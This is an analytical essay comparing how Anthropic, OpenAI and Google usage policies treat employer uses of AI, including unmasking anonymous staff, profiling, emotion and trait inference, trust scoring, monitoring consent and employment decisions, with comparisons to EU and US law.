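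Putting the rule in writing has consequences even if Anthropic was already enforcing it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warned companies building on Claude that their customers and their own legal departments can now cite the explicit wording against them. For example, a vendor whose software identifies who answered an anonymous staff survey may have to explain to a cautious buyer what the feature is for.

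That vendor also has to consider the ban on building surveillance tools, because the unmasking clause is in the same section. If the vendor advertises its product as a way to find and watch disloyal employees, it probably cannot use Claude to write the software.

### What an employer looking for a leaker could argue

A company might ask Claude to help identify an unnamed employee whom a newspaper quoted about the company's secret plan to close a factory. The company would probably argue that its purpose is to protect confidential information, not to harass, intimidate or harm anyone. If it later dismissed the employee, it could call the dismissal a consequence of the investigation and not its purpose.

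The argument is partly persuasive. Anthropic's example of doxxing suggests malicious conduct, which is different from an employer enforcing a confidentiality agreement through a fair procedure. The policy also permits employers to use Claude in disciplinary decisions under certain conditions, so Anthropic cannot consider every dismissal a prohibited harm.

But losing a job is a harm in the ordinary sense of the word. If the company has already decided to dismiss whoever spoke to the newspaper, it can hardly claim to want the name for some other reason. A company that wants to learn how the plan got out, so that it can restrict access next time, has a better case. If the employee was reporting wrongdoing, the law may forbid retaliation, and the company would then also risk breaking Anthropic's separate rule against illegal activity.

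The word "surveil" is a bigger problem for the company than the others. Harassment, intimidation and harm all suggest ill will, so an employer can answer them by showing that it acted fairly. But watching a suspect is still surveillance even if the employer does it politely, for sound business reasons and with its lawyers' approval.

This matters because a model's guess about who wrote something can easily be wrong. If Claude narrows the list to four people, a careful company would want more evidence before accusing anyone, and it might read their messages for the next month. It would then have identified them in order to surveil them, which the clause forbids. A company that stopped at Claude's guess would have a better argument that it had complied with the clause, even though it would be treating its employees less carefully.

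Anthropic does not define "surveil", but the word makes more sense as something the user plans to do after identifying the person than as part of the identification. If comparing employees' writing with the newspaper's quotations already counted as surveillance, nearly every attempt to unmask someone would violate the clause, and the purpose condition would hardly narrow it. The tracking clause in the same section is probably the best guide to the word's meaning.

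An employer that wins this argument must still comply with the tracking clause, which can cover a search of stored messages regardless of the employer's purpose. The employer might reply that it cannot be targeting a person before it has a suspect. That reply is more convincing if the employer checks which accounts opened the factory plan than if it gives Claude the messages of forty named employees.

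The exceptions at the end of the section offer little help, because none of them mentions workplace investigations.

### Selling profiles or giving them to others

Anthropic put its new rule on selling profiles in another section, with the rules on privacy and identity. It forbids compiling, aggregating or enriching personal data from multiple sources to build profiles "for sale, licensing, or disclosure to third parties" unless the people profiled know and agree. Enriching data means adding details from other sources, such as matching a list of email addresses with home addresses and estimated incomes.

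The rule requires both "awareness and agreement", so a sentence in a privacy notice would not be enough by itself. But it applies only to profiling "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy", which greatly reduces what it covers. A data broker that sells profiles to furniture shops without telling the people profiled does not obviously break the rule, because advertising furniture is not a prohibited use.

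The clause matters more when the buyer does something Anthropic forbids. For example, a background-check firm might use Claude to combine employees' social media accounts, property records and club memberships, and then sell the profiles to an employer that wants to track who is meeting union organizers. The clause means that the firm's own work can be a violation, whereas without it the firm could say that it only supplied information and the employer did the tracking.

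It is unclear how much the firm has to know. The phrase "in furtherance of" suggests that the profiles must be meant to help with the prohibited use, which would protect a firm whose customer deceived it. A firm that never asks why its customers want the profiles is a harder case, and the policy does not require it to ask.

The clause does not cover an employer that builds profiles for its own use, because the employer is not selling them or disclosing them to a third party. If it sends them to an outside recruiter or an insurer, the clause applies, but the employer breaks it only if the profiles serve a prohibited use.

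Of the 2026 changes discussed here, this one best fits Anthropic's description of a clarification. It extends existing rules to suppliers without forbidding a new kind of end use. The change has little effect on companies that sell personal data for ordinary marketing, although they must still comply with privacy law and the rule on collecting private information without permission.

### Legality and authorization

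OpenAI's January 2024 policy left most of these questions to the law. Its rules for people building on OpenAI's services required them to comply with "applicable legal requirements" when collecting, processing, disclosing, inferring or generating personal data. An employer therefore had to check whether the law allowed its plans, and the answer could differ between two offices of the same company.

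The privacy sentence that OpenAI introduced in October 2025 and still uses instead requires authorization from the individuals whose private or sensitive information is at stake. For private information, a test of legality usually gives an employer more freedom than a test of authorization, but the comparison depends partly on the information.

The law often lets employers use personal data without consent. In the European Union, for example, consent is one of several legal grounds for processing it, and an employer can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead. The company looking for the newspaper's source might have such an interest, which would have satisfied the January 2024 rule on personal data. The newer sentence requires authorization even if the company has a good reason.

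Authorization is also nearly impossible to get from an anonymous person. The company cannot ask the source for permission to identify them until it has already done so. It could ask all its employees in advance to agree to leak investigations, but if even one refused, it would not have permission to search everyone's private information.

An employer with authorization must still obey the law. OpenAI writes that its rules "are no substitute for legal requirements". In some countries an employee's consent may not count because the employee was in no position to refuse, in which case the employer is acting illegally despite having authorization.

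The older rule was stricter in one respect, because it applied to all personal data, while the newer one protects only private or sensitive information. A file made entirely from public posts may therefore not violate the newer rule. The fire-exit review is a harder case because, although the posts are public, the reviewer chose to keep their identity private and the company wants the model to reveal it.

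OpenAI's sentence also applies regardless of purpose. Read literally, it could stop the hospital from identifying the person who threatened the nurse, if that required using private information without the person's authorization. Anthropic's unmasking clause would allow the identification. The hospital could argue that identifying someone who sends threats does not compromise their privacy in the sense OpenAI means, but it would be relying more on OpenAI's judgment than on the text.

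Google uses both kinds of test. Its 2023 policy banned generating personally identifying information for distribution or other harms, so the rule depended on what a customer planned to do with the information. The December 2024 policy lists using personal data without legally required consent as an example of violating someone's rights. Under that rule, an employer needs consent only where the law requires it, but Google's separate ban on tracking or monitoring people without their consent applies everywhere.

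Whether the employer needs consent under Google's policy therefore depends on which rule applies. Comparing one review with employees' public posts looks more like a single use of personal data, which the policy allows without consent if the law does. If the employer has the model check the job site every week and name the author of each new complaint, it is monitoring people and needs their consent even where the law does not require it.

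## Rules on inferring emotions, sensitive traits and trustworthiness

An employer can also use a model to infer things about its staff that nobody has written down. A logistics company might give a model its workers' chat messages, recordings of their calls with the dispatch office, and their managers' notes to find out who is angry or worn out, who probably belongs to a union, and who can be trusted with the keys to the cage where it stores phones and watches. Each answer would be an inference and could easily be wrong. For example, a driver's messages might be curt because the driver is furious or because they were typed quickly at a fuel stop.

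Rules on inference can apply even when an employer obtained its data properly. If staff have agreed to let a company read their messages, the company still has to check whether it may use those messages to infer their moods.

### Emotions

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no rule about emotions. Its tracking clause covered behavior and communication, so the logistics company needed its workers' consent before using Claude to track their moods through their messages. If the workers consented, no clause specifically prohibited this.

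In June 2024 Anthropic forbade everyone to build or support "emotional recognition systems or techniques that are used to infer people's emotions". This tightened the policy, because the new rule had no exceptions. The tracking clause in the same section barred tracking someone's emotional state only if they had not consented, but customers had to follow both clauses, so they could not use these systems even on people who had consented.

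Read literally, the ban also covered a lot of harmless software. A shop that asks Claude to sort customer reviews into angry and satisfied is inferring people's emotions, and so is a help desk that passes frustrated callers to a senior colleague. Anthropic probably didn't mean to forbid either use, but the text made no exception for them.

In its announcement, Anthropic described a narrower aim, saying it had added the language to stop people from inferring emotions "for use cases like interrogation". The nearest workplace equivalent is an investigator who asks Claude whether a worker accused of theft sounds nervous on a recording. Interrogation was only an example, so the announcement does not contradict the policy, but it gave little idea of how much the rule covered. An employer that read only the announcement could have concluded that it was free to monitor morale, while the policy it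 had agreed to prohibited inferring any worker's emotions for any reason.

Anthropic's current policy is looser. It forbids systems that infer a person's emotions, "except for medical or safety reasons". Under this exception, the logistics company could ask Claude to flag messages suggesting that a worker is considering suicide or that a driver is about to drive a truck while enraged. It could not ask which workers are unhappy enough to resign, because keeping staff is neither a medical nor a safety reason.

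Burnout is a harder case. The company could call it a medical matter, and exhausted drivers do cause accidents. But a list of exhausted workers is as useful for deciding whom to lay off as for deciding who needs a rest. The exception does not require a doctor's involvement or limit who can see the results.

An employer with a medical or safety reason must also comply with the tracking clause. That clause still named emotional state in the September 2025 policy, as quoted by Gizmodo. Anthropic has since removed those words, but employers gained little because a model usually has to judge someone's mood from a face, a voice or a message, and the clause still requires consent to track people by monitoring their biometrics or communications.

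The exception for analysis or tracking that people have agreed to could matter more, because it applies to the whole section, including the emotion clause. Read literally, it allows emotion recognition for any reason if a worker agrees. That reading suits a mood-diary app that people choose to install. It is less convincing for an employer with three hundred drivers, because the emotion clause has its own exception, which does not mention consent.

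If the company only wants to know about general morale, it would be safer to use anonymized analysis, which Anthropic permits. For example, it could check whether the mood in the warehouse worsened after a change of shifts. The emotion clause also refers to the emotions of a person rather than those of a department.

OpenAI's rule covers fewer places but has a stricter exception. Its policy of October 2025 forbids inferring an individual's emotions "in the workplace and educational settings", except when this is necessary for medical or safety reasons. The shop can therefore sort its reviews, but the logistics company has to show that the inference is necessary, which is difficult if a supervisor could ask the drivers how they are.

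Consent probably makes no difference under OpenAI's rule on inferring emotions. The rule is in a list of things customers may "never" do. Two other items on that list, on facial recognition databases and on imitating someone's likeness, apply only without consent. The emotion item has no such condition, so OpenAI seems to have left it out on purpose.

The limit to workplaces leaves some cases unclear. A call center's recording contains the voices of an employee and a customer, and an employer that wants to measure only the customer's anger could reasonably argue that it is not inferring emotions in the workplace. A recruiter who wants a model to rate an applicant's enthusiasm on video could argue that the applicant is at home and is not an employee, but that argument is weaker because a job interview is plainly about work. These questions do not arise under Anthropic's rule, which applies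 everywhere.

### Union membership and other sensitive traits

In June 2024 Anthropic also banned using Claude for biometric categorization, which means sorting people into groups by their faces, voices or other bodily data. The rule covered inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, and the current version has the same list. When Anthropic announced the ban, it gave race and religious beliefs as examples but did not mention union membership, which is probably the item that interests employers most.

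Union membership isn't visible in a face, but a company could infer it by photographing a picket line and matching the faces with its staff badges. The company would have a weak argument that the faces only identify the workers and that it infers their membership from where they were standing. The rule forbids using Claude "as part of" a categorization system, and this system depends on the faces. The company would also have to comply with the tracking clause, which names facial recognition.

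The rule's restriction to biometric data matters more in practice. The logistics company could, without any photographs, ask Claude to read everyone's messages and list the people who seem to support the union. The biometric rule still does not name this kind of inference. The tracking clause has probably covered it since November 2026, because the company would be monitoring communications to learn about workers' associations, but that clause does not apply to workers who consent.

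Anthropic's guidance against profiling people by sensitive characteristics is wider because it is not limited to biometric data, but it applies only to agents. A manager who has Claude open the workplace chat system and collect a week of messages is using an agent, but it is not obvious that a manager who pastes the same messages into a chat with Claude is. The guidance would therefore treat the two managers differently, even if they ended up with the same list of workers.

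An employer that acts on such a list may also break Anthropic's rule on discrimination. In 2024 that rule covered promoting discrimination based on protected attributes or "any other identifying trait", which could have included union membership. The current rule omits that phrase, names more attributes, including caste and disability, and forbids engaging in discrimination as well as promoting it. Using Claude to give union supporters the worst routes is therefore more clearly the kind of conduct the rule covers, but a company could more easily argue that the rule does not protect union membership.

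OpenAI's rule on traits covers much more than Anthropic's. It forbids evaluating or classifying people based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and its examples include inferring sensitive attributes. Messages to colleagues are social behavior, so the company could not use OpenAI's models to identify union supporters from them. The rule has no exception for people who consent.

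Taken literally, the rule would forbid a lot of ordinary management. A recruiter who asks ChatGPT which applicants speak Polish is classifying people by a personal trait, and a manager who asks for help describing how well someone works with others is evaluating social behavior. OpenAI can't mean to forbid all of this, because the same policy lets customers automate high-stakes employment decisions if a human reviews them. The rule's examples (social scoring, profiling and inferring sensitive attributes) are a better guide to what OpenAI wants to stop. But "profiling" can describe almost any analysis of a person, so employers have to guess which uses OpenAI would forbid.

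### Scores for trust and behavior

The logistics company could ask a model to rate each worker from one to ten before deciding who gets the keys to the cage. This resembles social scoring, which Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Social Scoring* defines as using AI to give people or organizations a numerical score based on their behaviors, characteristics or interactions. The lab adds that these scores can determine who gets services, benefits or opportunities.

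Anthropic's 2023 policy barred businesses from using Claude to score or rate people on their "trustworthiness or social behavior". In 2024 the company extended the ban to everyone and dropped the label "social scoring". Neither version had an exception, and both applied regardless of what happened to the person afterwards. An employer could not use Claude to rate its workers' trustworthiness, even if it told them about the ratings and they agreed.

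Anthropic's current rule forbids such scores only "without notification or their consent". Either one appears to be enough, so the company can rate its workers' trustworthiness once it has told them. Anthropic previously forbade every employer from doing this. The change is the largest loosening among the rules on inference.

The rule does not specify what the notice must contain. A worker might learn only that the company "uses AI to assess risk", without seeing the score, the reasons for it or the data behind it. The company will usually need consent under the tracking clause to build the score from messages or browsing records, but it has more freedom with managers' notes and stock counts. Separate conditions apply if the company uses the score to discipline or dismiss anyone.

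Anthropic may have had good reasons to loosen the rule. The old ban, taken literally, prevented an online marketplace from using Claude to rate its sellers' reliability, even though sellers know about such ratings and buyers depend on them. But Anthropic could have allowed seller ratings without also letting companies rate employees with secret formulas, which the new rule permits as long as the employees know that a formula exists.

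OpenAI's October 2025 policy is stricter. It bans social scoring even when the customer gives notice. It also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Asking a model which warehouse workers are likely to steal, before anything has gone missing, is very close to what this rule describes. This particular ban does not apply if watches disappeared during three night shifts and the company asks who had the keys on all three, because that question starts from facts about an event.

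Google has no clause specifically about emotions, sensitive traits or trust scores. An employer using its models has to rely on Google's more general rules, such as the ban on monitoring people without their consent.

### When Anthropic loosened its rules

Anthropic probably added the emotion exception and the notice condition for scores in September 2025. Both archived copies of the June 2024 policy contain the older, unconditional bans, so the changes came later. The agent guidance that Anthropic published with the 2025 policy uses the phrase "without notification or consent". The scoring rule's wording is almost the same, which suggests that Anthropic was already drafting rules in these terms.

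There is also some weaker evidence against the alternative that both changes came in November 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* summarizes that version's changes and mentions neither emotions nor scores. But a model wrote the summary, and it also omits Anthropic's rewriting of the tracking clause, so it could have missed these changes too.

The date of the rule changes matters because Anthropic said, when it announced the 2025 policy, that one of its updates "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". If that statement covered emotions and scores, and both rules changed in that version, it was wrong, because an employer that scored its staff openly would have gone from breaking the policy to following it.

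Anthropic's statement described its reworded rules for police, so it probably did not cover the rules on emotions and scores, which are separate clauses that apply to everyone. However, both sets of rules are in the same section of the policy, and Anthropic went on to say that it still restricted profiling. A reader wondering whether an employer could now score its workers might well have concluded that nothing had changed.

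On this narrower reading, Anthropic said nothing false, but it told customers about the part of the section that had stayed the same and left out the parts it had loosened. The rest of the post doesn't mention emotions or scores either. The post was presented as a partial summary, so a careful customer had reason to compare the two policies.

If the changes came in November 2026 instead, the 2025 statement does not apply to them. They would then be exceptions to Anthropic's claim that most of its 2026 changes clarified existing rules, because they permit something the old text banned outright.

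### The resemblance to European law

Several of these rules closely resemble the bans on certain uses of AI in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act. Those bans began to apply on 2 February 2025.

| Inference | Article 5 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned everywhere, with the same exception | Banned in workplaces and education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons |
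| Sensitive traits | Banned if inferred from biometric data; six kinds of trait listed | Banned if inferred from biometric data; same list | Banned whether inferred from behavior, traits or biometric data |
| Social scores | Banned if they lead to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | Banned without notice or consent | Banned |
| Risk of committing a crime | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits | No separate rule; predictive policing is banned as an example of tracking | Banned if based solely on personal traits or profiling |

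The strongest evidence that Anthropic borrowed from the Act is its list of sensitive traits, which has the same items in the same order as Article 5. The EU's older data protection law has a similar list, but the items are in a different order and include health. Anthropic announced its list in May 2024, two months after the European Parliament approved the Act and almost three months before the Act entered into force. Anthropic later changed "people's emotions" to the "emotions of a natural person", which is also closer to the wording of Article 5.

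Anthropic's announcements do not name the Act. In 2024 the company said it considers "an evolving landscape of laws and regulations" when it revises its policy, and in 2025 it mentioned regulatory developments. Those remarks are consistent with Anthropic having borrowed from Article 5, but they don't link any particular rule to it.

Article 5 of the Act has no exception for people who know about a score or agree to it, so Anthropic must have taken the notice condition in its scoring rule from somewhere else. An employer in Germany could therefore comply with Anthropic's rule by telling its workers about their trust scores, and still break the law if it used the scores to treat them unfairly.

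OpenAI came closer to giving a legal reason. According to its changelog, it revised its policies on 29 January 2025 "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", four days before the bans in Article 5 began to apply. The timing suggests that OpenAI had the Act in mind, as does its later policy, where five of the six items on the "never" list have a counterpart in Article 5. But the changelog does not name a law or describe the clauses that changed. The policy included the rules on emotions, traits and scores by October 2025, but the changelog alone does not show whether OpenAI added them then or in January.

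In either case, OpenAI tightened its policy for employers in countries where no law forbids them to infer a worker's mood, because these rules apply to customers worldwide. "Clarify" would therefore be a poor description of what the rules do.

Even in the EU, developers' rules can be stricter than the law. The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, and the European Commission interpreted the workplace ban the same way in its February 2025 guidelines. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a company in France that uses a model to judge its workers' moods from the words in their messages, though data protection law still applies. OpenAI's rule forbids this because it covers inferring emotions from any kind of data. Anthropic's emotion rule isn't limited to biometric data either, so the company could not use Claude for this unless it had a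 medical or safety reason or could rely on its workers' agreement.

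## Whose permission counts when an employer monitors staff

An accounting firm gives each of its eighty employees a laptop. New hires sign a page confirming they have received the staff handbook, in which the firm reserves the right to monitor its computers. The firm now suspects an employee plans to leave and take clients, so it wants Claude to search everyone's browsing records and chat messages for signs of this.

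An employer may own the laptops, tell its staff about the monitoring and get their signatures. That is clearly enough under some of Anthropic's rules but doubtful under others, because different rules require permission from different people.

### Four tests for permission

Anthropic's tracking clause forbids tracking people "without that person's consent", so the monitored person must agree. Its guidance on agents forbids some tracking "without notification or consent", which makes notice an alternative to consent. For tools that intercept communications or monitor devices, the equipment's owner must give permission, because Anthropic forbids creating or installing them "without authorization of the system owner". Anthropic also forbids violating people's privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", so what that rule allows depends on where the employer and its staff are.

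| Test | Whose permission | Where Anthropic applies it | Does the accounting firm pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The monitored person's | Tracking people | Disputed |
| Notice | Nobody's, but the person must know | Agents that track people; trust scores | Probably, for monitoring the handbook describes |
| System-owner authorization | The owner's | Tools that intercept communications or monitor devices | Yes, on its own laptops |
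| The law | Varies by country and state | Privacy rights | Often in the United States; in Europe, only with a better legal ground than the signature |

An employer has to pass every test that applies to what it is doing.

Some of Anthropic's rules don't say who has to give permission. The agent guidance forbids installing monitoring software "without authorization", in a list that also mentions malware and backdoors, so the permission meant is probably the system owner's. The same list forbids using someone's stored credentials to get into their account without authorization, which is harder to interpret at work. If the firm's IT administrator has an agent open an employee's mailbox with the employee's saved password, the firm can claim the mailbox as its own, but the employee can still object to the use of a password that wasn't the firm's. The administrator would do better to use the firm's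 own access rights.

OpenAI mostly requires the individual's permission, but it uses two words for it. Its general privacy sentence requires authorization, while its rules on facial recognition databases and on imitating someone's likeness require consent. The facial recognition rule refers to the consent of the "data subject", a term from European data-protection law, so OpenAI may have meant consent in the strict European sense there. An employer could argue that authorization is looser, such as a signature on a form. Nothing else in the policy supports that distinction, and OpenAI may just have varied its wording.

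None of the three developers defines consent in its policy, though Anthropic defines other terms when it wants every customer to read them the same way. For example, it defines a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction" and explains who is qualified to review the model's advice. Anthropic has also used "consent" loosely. In its August 2025 announcement, it referred to finding vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent, but its current policy requires the owner's authorization.

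An employer therefore has to decide whether "consent" means whatever local law accepts as consent or, in the everyday sense, agreeing to something that one could have refused. The everyday meaning fits the tracking clause better. Anthropic refers to the law in its rule on privacy rights but not in the tracking clause, which suggests that it did not want the tracking rule to vary with local law. Still, a company with American lawyers will probably interpret the word as they do.

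### The system-owner clause

The computer-security section of Anthropic's policy deals mainly with break-ins. It forbids exploiting weaknesses in someone else's system, writing malware and gaining access through deception. Ownership of the system is a sensible test for break-ins, because the same program can be spyware when a stranger installs it and ordinary administrative software when the IT department does.

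The clause on monitoring tools protects the firm more than its staff. A team leader who uses Claude to write a program that records keystrokes, and installs it on a subordinate's laptop without telling the firm, breaks the rule because the firm owns the laptop and did not authorize the program. If the firm's directors order the same program, they have authorized it themselves. The section also forbids bypassing monitoring tools without authorization, so an employee who asks Claude how to switch the program off may be violating the section.

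The directors still need to comply with the tracking clause. They could argue that they already do, because the computer-security clause deals more specifically with intercepting communications, and lawyers often let a specific rule prevail over a general one. On that view, Anthropic settled whose permission matters when it chose the system owner's.

That argument is weak because both clauses are prohibitions, and conduct that one allows can still violate the other. Anthropic places both among the standards that apply to all users and all uses. The computer-security section ends with a list of exceptions, including security testing on systems the user owns or operates. But these exceptions cover only what "this section" prohibits, and the tracking clause is in another section.

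The two clauses also tend to apply at different stages. To have Claude write or install a monitoring tool, the IT department needs the system owner's authorization and must comply with the separate ban on building tools for prohibited surveillance. When the firm later gives Claude the records to analyze, the tracking clause applies, and who owns the laptop no longer matters. A tool that reports which laptops lack a security update causes no difficulty at either stage, because it monitors machines rather than people. As the system's owner, the firm can authorize a tool that records each person's web searches, but it may not use Claude to track people with the results unless they have consented.

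The system owner isn't always obvious. If an accountant reads work email on a personal phone, the firm needs the accountant's authorization to put a monitoring tool on it, because the accountant owns the phone. In this case, the ownership test and the consent test both protect the accountant. When the accountant works from home, the firm owns the laptop but not the home network. A tool that captured all the traffic on that network would also pick up the family's messages, and the firm could not authorize that by itself.

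Permission would more naturally come from the business in charge of a laptop or chat account than from the company that owns the system. Read literally, the clause would require authorization from the owner, which is the leasing company for a leased laptop and the vendor for a hosted chat service. Anthropic probably wouldn't insist on this, because its exception for security testing treats operating a system much like owning it.

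The monitoring clause is fairly recent. Anthropic's 2023 policy forbade unauthorized access to computers but did not mention monitoring tools or system owners, and neither did its policy of 6 June 2024. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions of the policy, including one effective on 26 June 2024 that is easy to confuse with the 6 June text. Anthropic announced the computer-security section as an addition to the September 2025 version. It probably added the monitoring clause at the same time, but could have added it to the section in November 2026.

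Anthropic said it added the new section because of the risk of malware, cyberattacks and large-scale abuse as its models became better at operating computers. That reason fits a test based on ownership. It also suggests that Anthropic was not trying to settle what employers may do to their own staff. The section tightened the rules for a manager acting without the company's knowledge but changed little for an employer that authorizes its own tools.

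### Anthropic's guidance on agents

Anthropic first published its guidance on agents in August 2025, when it announced that year's policy. The phrase about notification and consent joins the two with "or", which greatly helps employers. Employees cannot consent to monitoring they have never heard of, so a firm that has their consent has nearly always notified them too. If either is enough, an employer in practice only has to notify its staff.

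The accounting firm could then email its eighty employees on Monday and have an agent start reviewing their browsing records on Tuesday. Nobody would have to reply, and an employee who objected could not stop the monitoring.

If the firm needed consent, it would have to deal with refusals. Suppose two of the eighty employees say no. The agent would have to skip their browsing records, which is easy, but their chat messages are also in the accounts of colleagues who said yes. The firm would have to keep the agent from using those messages to track the two who refused. An employee who had agreed might also change their mind, and it would then be hard to call the monitoring consensual.

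The phrase can also be read more strictly, as requiring both notice and consent, just as a law against driving without a license or insurance requires both. That reading would match the policy. But Anthropic's tracking clause mentions only consent, so if Anthropic had wanted the same test in the guidance, it had no reason to add notification.

Even on a generous reading, the guidance covers only part of what the firm wants to do. It lists people's online activities, behaviors and movements, but not their communications, and the policy has required consent for tracking communications since 2023. The firm therefore had a much better case for using an agent to go through browsing records with notice alone than for having it read the chat messages.

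The guidance also does not specify what a notification must contain. Few employees who read a sentence about computer monitoring in a 2021 handbook would realize that an AI agent might one day study which websites they visit. An email describing the search would be better notice, but the guidance does not require one.

Another of the guidance's examples forbids "mass surveillance across multiple websites or platforms" to contact people or take other targeted action, and it doesn't mention notice or consent. The firm might want an agent to check its employees' public profiles on a dozen job sites and offer a raise to anyone who seems to be looking for work. Telling employees in advance might not bring this within the rules. The firm would instead have to argue that watching eighty people isn't mass surveillance, which may well be right.

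The wording on notification was the same in December 2025 as in the version Anthropic dated 16 March 2026 and in a copy stored on 24 July 2026. All three predate the current policy, so they don't show whether Anthropic has changed the guidance since November to match the new tracking clause. If it hasn't, the two documents now openly conflict over browsing records.

An employer facing this conflict between the documents could fairly say that it followed Anthropic's own explanation of the rules. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and customers naturally look to a developer's help page for guidance. But the guidance opens by requiring every use of agents to comply with the policy, and the current policy makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. The employer would therefore have good reason to ask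 for leniency, but its claim to have complied would be weak.

### Consent at work in European and US law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. If a document asks for consent and also covers other matters, the request must stand apart from the rest. A sentence about monitoring on page 40 of a handbook would fail that last requirement, whether or not the employee had a free choice.

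The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, judged in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* that employees were unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. It gave camera monitoring as an example and concluded that employers should not rely on consent for most processing of staff data.

The board did allow exceptions. It described an employer that lets a film crew into part of an office and asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Their consent is valid because those who refuse are not penalized and get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming.

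European employers can still monitor staff lawfully on another legal ground, such as their legitimate interests, if they tell people about the monitoring and keep it proportionate. An employer in Dublin might therefore lawfully monitor staff without seeking their consent, but Anthropic's tracking clause requires it. If the employer starts collecting signatures to satisfy Anthropic, the regulators' guidance suggests that most of them would have little value as consent.

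In Germany, the Works Constitution Act also gives works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, a say over technical devices that monitor staff behavior or performance. An agreement with the works council can protect employees better than individual signatures would, since the council can negotiate terms that a new hire would usually have to accept. But the permission still comes from someone other than the employee, so on a literal reading it does not satisfy the tracking clause.

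US law is generally easier on employers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the main federal law on intercepting messages, allows an interception if one party to the communication has consented beforehand. Courts can infer consent from the circumstances, for example when an employee keeps using a phone line after a clear warning that the company records it. Some states are stricter about calls. California, for example, requires every party's consent to record a confidential call.

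The same act has an exception similar to Anthropic's system-owner test. The act's rules against accessing stored messages do not apply when the provider of the communications service has authorized the access. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied this exception to an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on the company's own server. The company did not need the agent's consent because it ran the system.

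Since May 2022, New York's Civil Rights Law has required private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to tell new hires in writing and to post the notice where staff can see it. Employees have to acknowledge the notice but don't have to agree to the monitoring, so a signed acknowledgment is not consent in the everyday sense. Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws.

### Whether a signed handbook is consent

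The accounting firm's best argument compares the accountant to a bank customer, whom Anthropic treats as having agreed to fraud screening. The customer has to accept screening to keep the account, just as the accountant has to accept monitoring to keep the job. Both signed a standard document and could have gone elsewhere, so if the customer consented, it is hard to see why the accountant didn't consent too.

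The firm can add that a stricter reading would prevent some employers that have to monitor their staff from using Claude to do so. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires them to review employees' business correspondence, including email, so a broker can't let its traders opt out. If only a free choice counted as consent, the broker could not use Claude to monitor a particular trader's messages for signs of misconduct, and Anthropic probably did not want that result.

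Anthropic also accepts notice in its consumer terms, which rely on an organization telling an employee that it may monitor and control the employee's Claude account. This is only modest support, because the terms are a different contract and cover a narrower kind of monitoring, but it shows that Anthropic does not consider workplace monitoring with notice alone inherently improper.

The accountants signed only to confirm that they had received the handbook, which someone can do while objecting to everything in it. Anthropic evidently distinguishes between telling people and asking them, because its rule on trust scores treats notification and consent as alternatives. If a signed notice counted as consent, almost any employer could satisfy the tracking clause by adding a signature line to its handbook, and the clause would protect very few employees.

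The comparison with a bank is also weaker than it looks. Most customers can open an account elsewhere within days, while an accountant who refuses monitoring may lose a salary. The bank's screening has a narrow purpose that customers can foresee, but the firm's handbook reserves a general right to monitor computers. The firm wants to use that right to have a model judge from the accountants' messages who is thinking of leaving, a use they may never have imagined.

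Courts in the United States and Europe have considered how much monitoring an employee knew about or accepted. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a sales representative knew that the company listened to sales calls, and a supervisor overheard a private call about a job interview elsewhere. A US federal appeals court held that consent to the monitoring of sales calls did not allow a supervisor to listen to a whole personal call. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the employee had signed company rules against using its computers for personal purposes. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation of his right to privacy, partly because the employer did not appear to have told him in advance how far its monitoring went or that it might read his messages.

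The case against is stronger for the page the accountants actually signed, because a receipt only shows that they were notified, and the tracking clause requires more than that. The case would be closer if each employee signed a statement agreeing that the firm may use an AI model to search their chat messages and browsing records for signs that they are taking clients. In the United States, the firm could reasonably call that consent and point to the bank customer. In Europe, that argument would be hard to make unless employees could refuse without penalty.

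To be safe everywhere, a firm could ask each employee separately, promise that refusing would have no consequences, and search only the records of those who agreed. It would probably miss an accountant planning to leave and take clients with them, since that person has the most reason to refuse.

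## Rules on employment decisions made with AI

Employers usually monitor staff so they can act on what they find. A supermarket chain might record how fast each cashier scans, which refunds they give and which shifts they miss. Suppose the cashiers have agreed to this, so the tracking rules allow it. The chain then asks a model who should get a written warning, who should lose their Saturday shifts and who should be dismissed.

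Developers may require human review of employment decisions made with AI, in which a person with authority to change the outcome examines the model's recommendation before it takes effect. They may also require disclosure, which means telling the worker that AI played a part in the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let employers use their models for these decisions if a person is involved, but only Anthropic's current policy requires disclosure.

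### Anthropic's ban and the conditions that replaced it

Anthropic's 2023 policy barred businesses from making automated decisions about people's employability or any "other employment determinations". For example, a retail chain could not use Claude to dismiss cashiers automatically.

Anthropic's 2023 policy did not define "automated". If Claude ranked a chain's cashiers and a manager then spent an hour on each file, the manager had made the decision and the ban probably did not apply, but if the manager signed a list of forty names in two minutes, it is hard to argue that the decision was not automated. The policy required professional review and disclosure only from businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice, so a chain whose managers made the decisions themselves had neither duty.

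In June 2024 Anthropic removed the ban and added employment to a list of high-risk uses, which it permitted under conditions. The entry covered résumé screening, hiring tools and "other employment determinations". A qualified professional "in that field" had to review the model's advice before anyone acted on it, and the user had to disclose that AI had helped. The review condition expressly covered decisions about an individual, such as a warning to a cashier.

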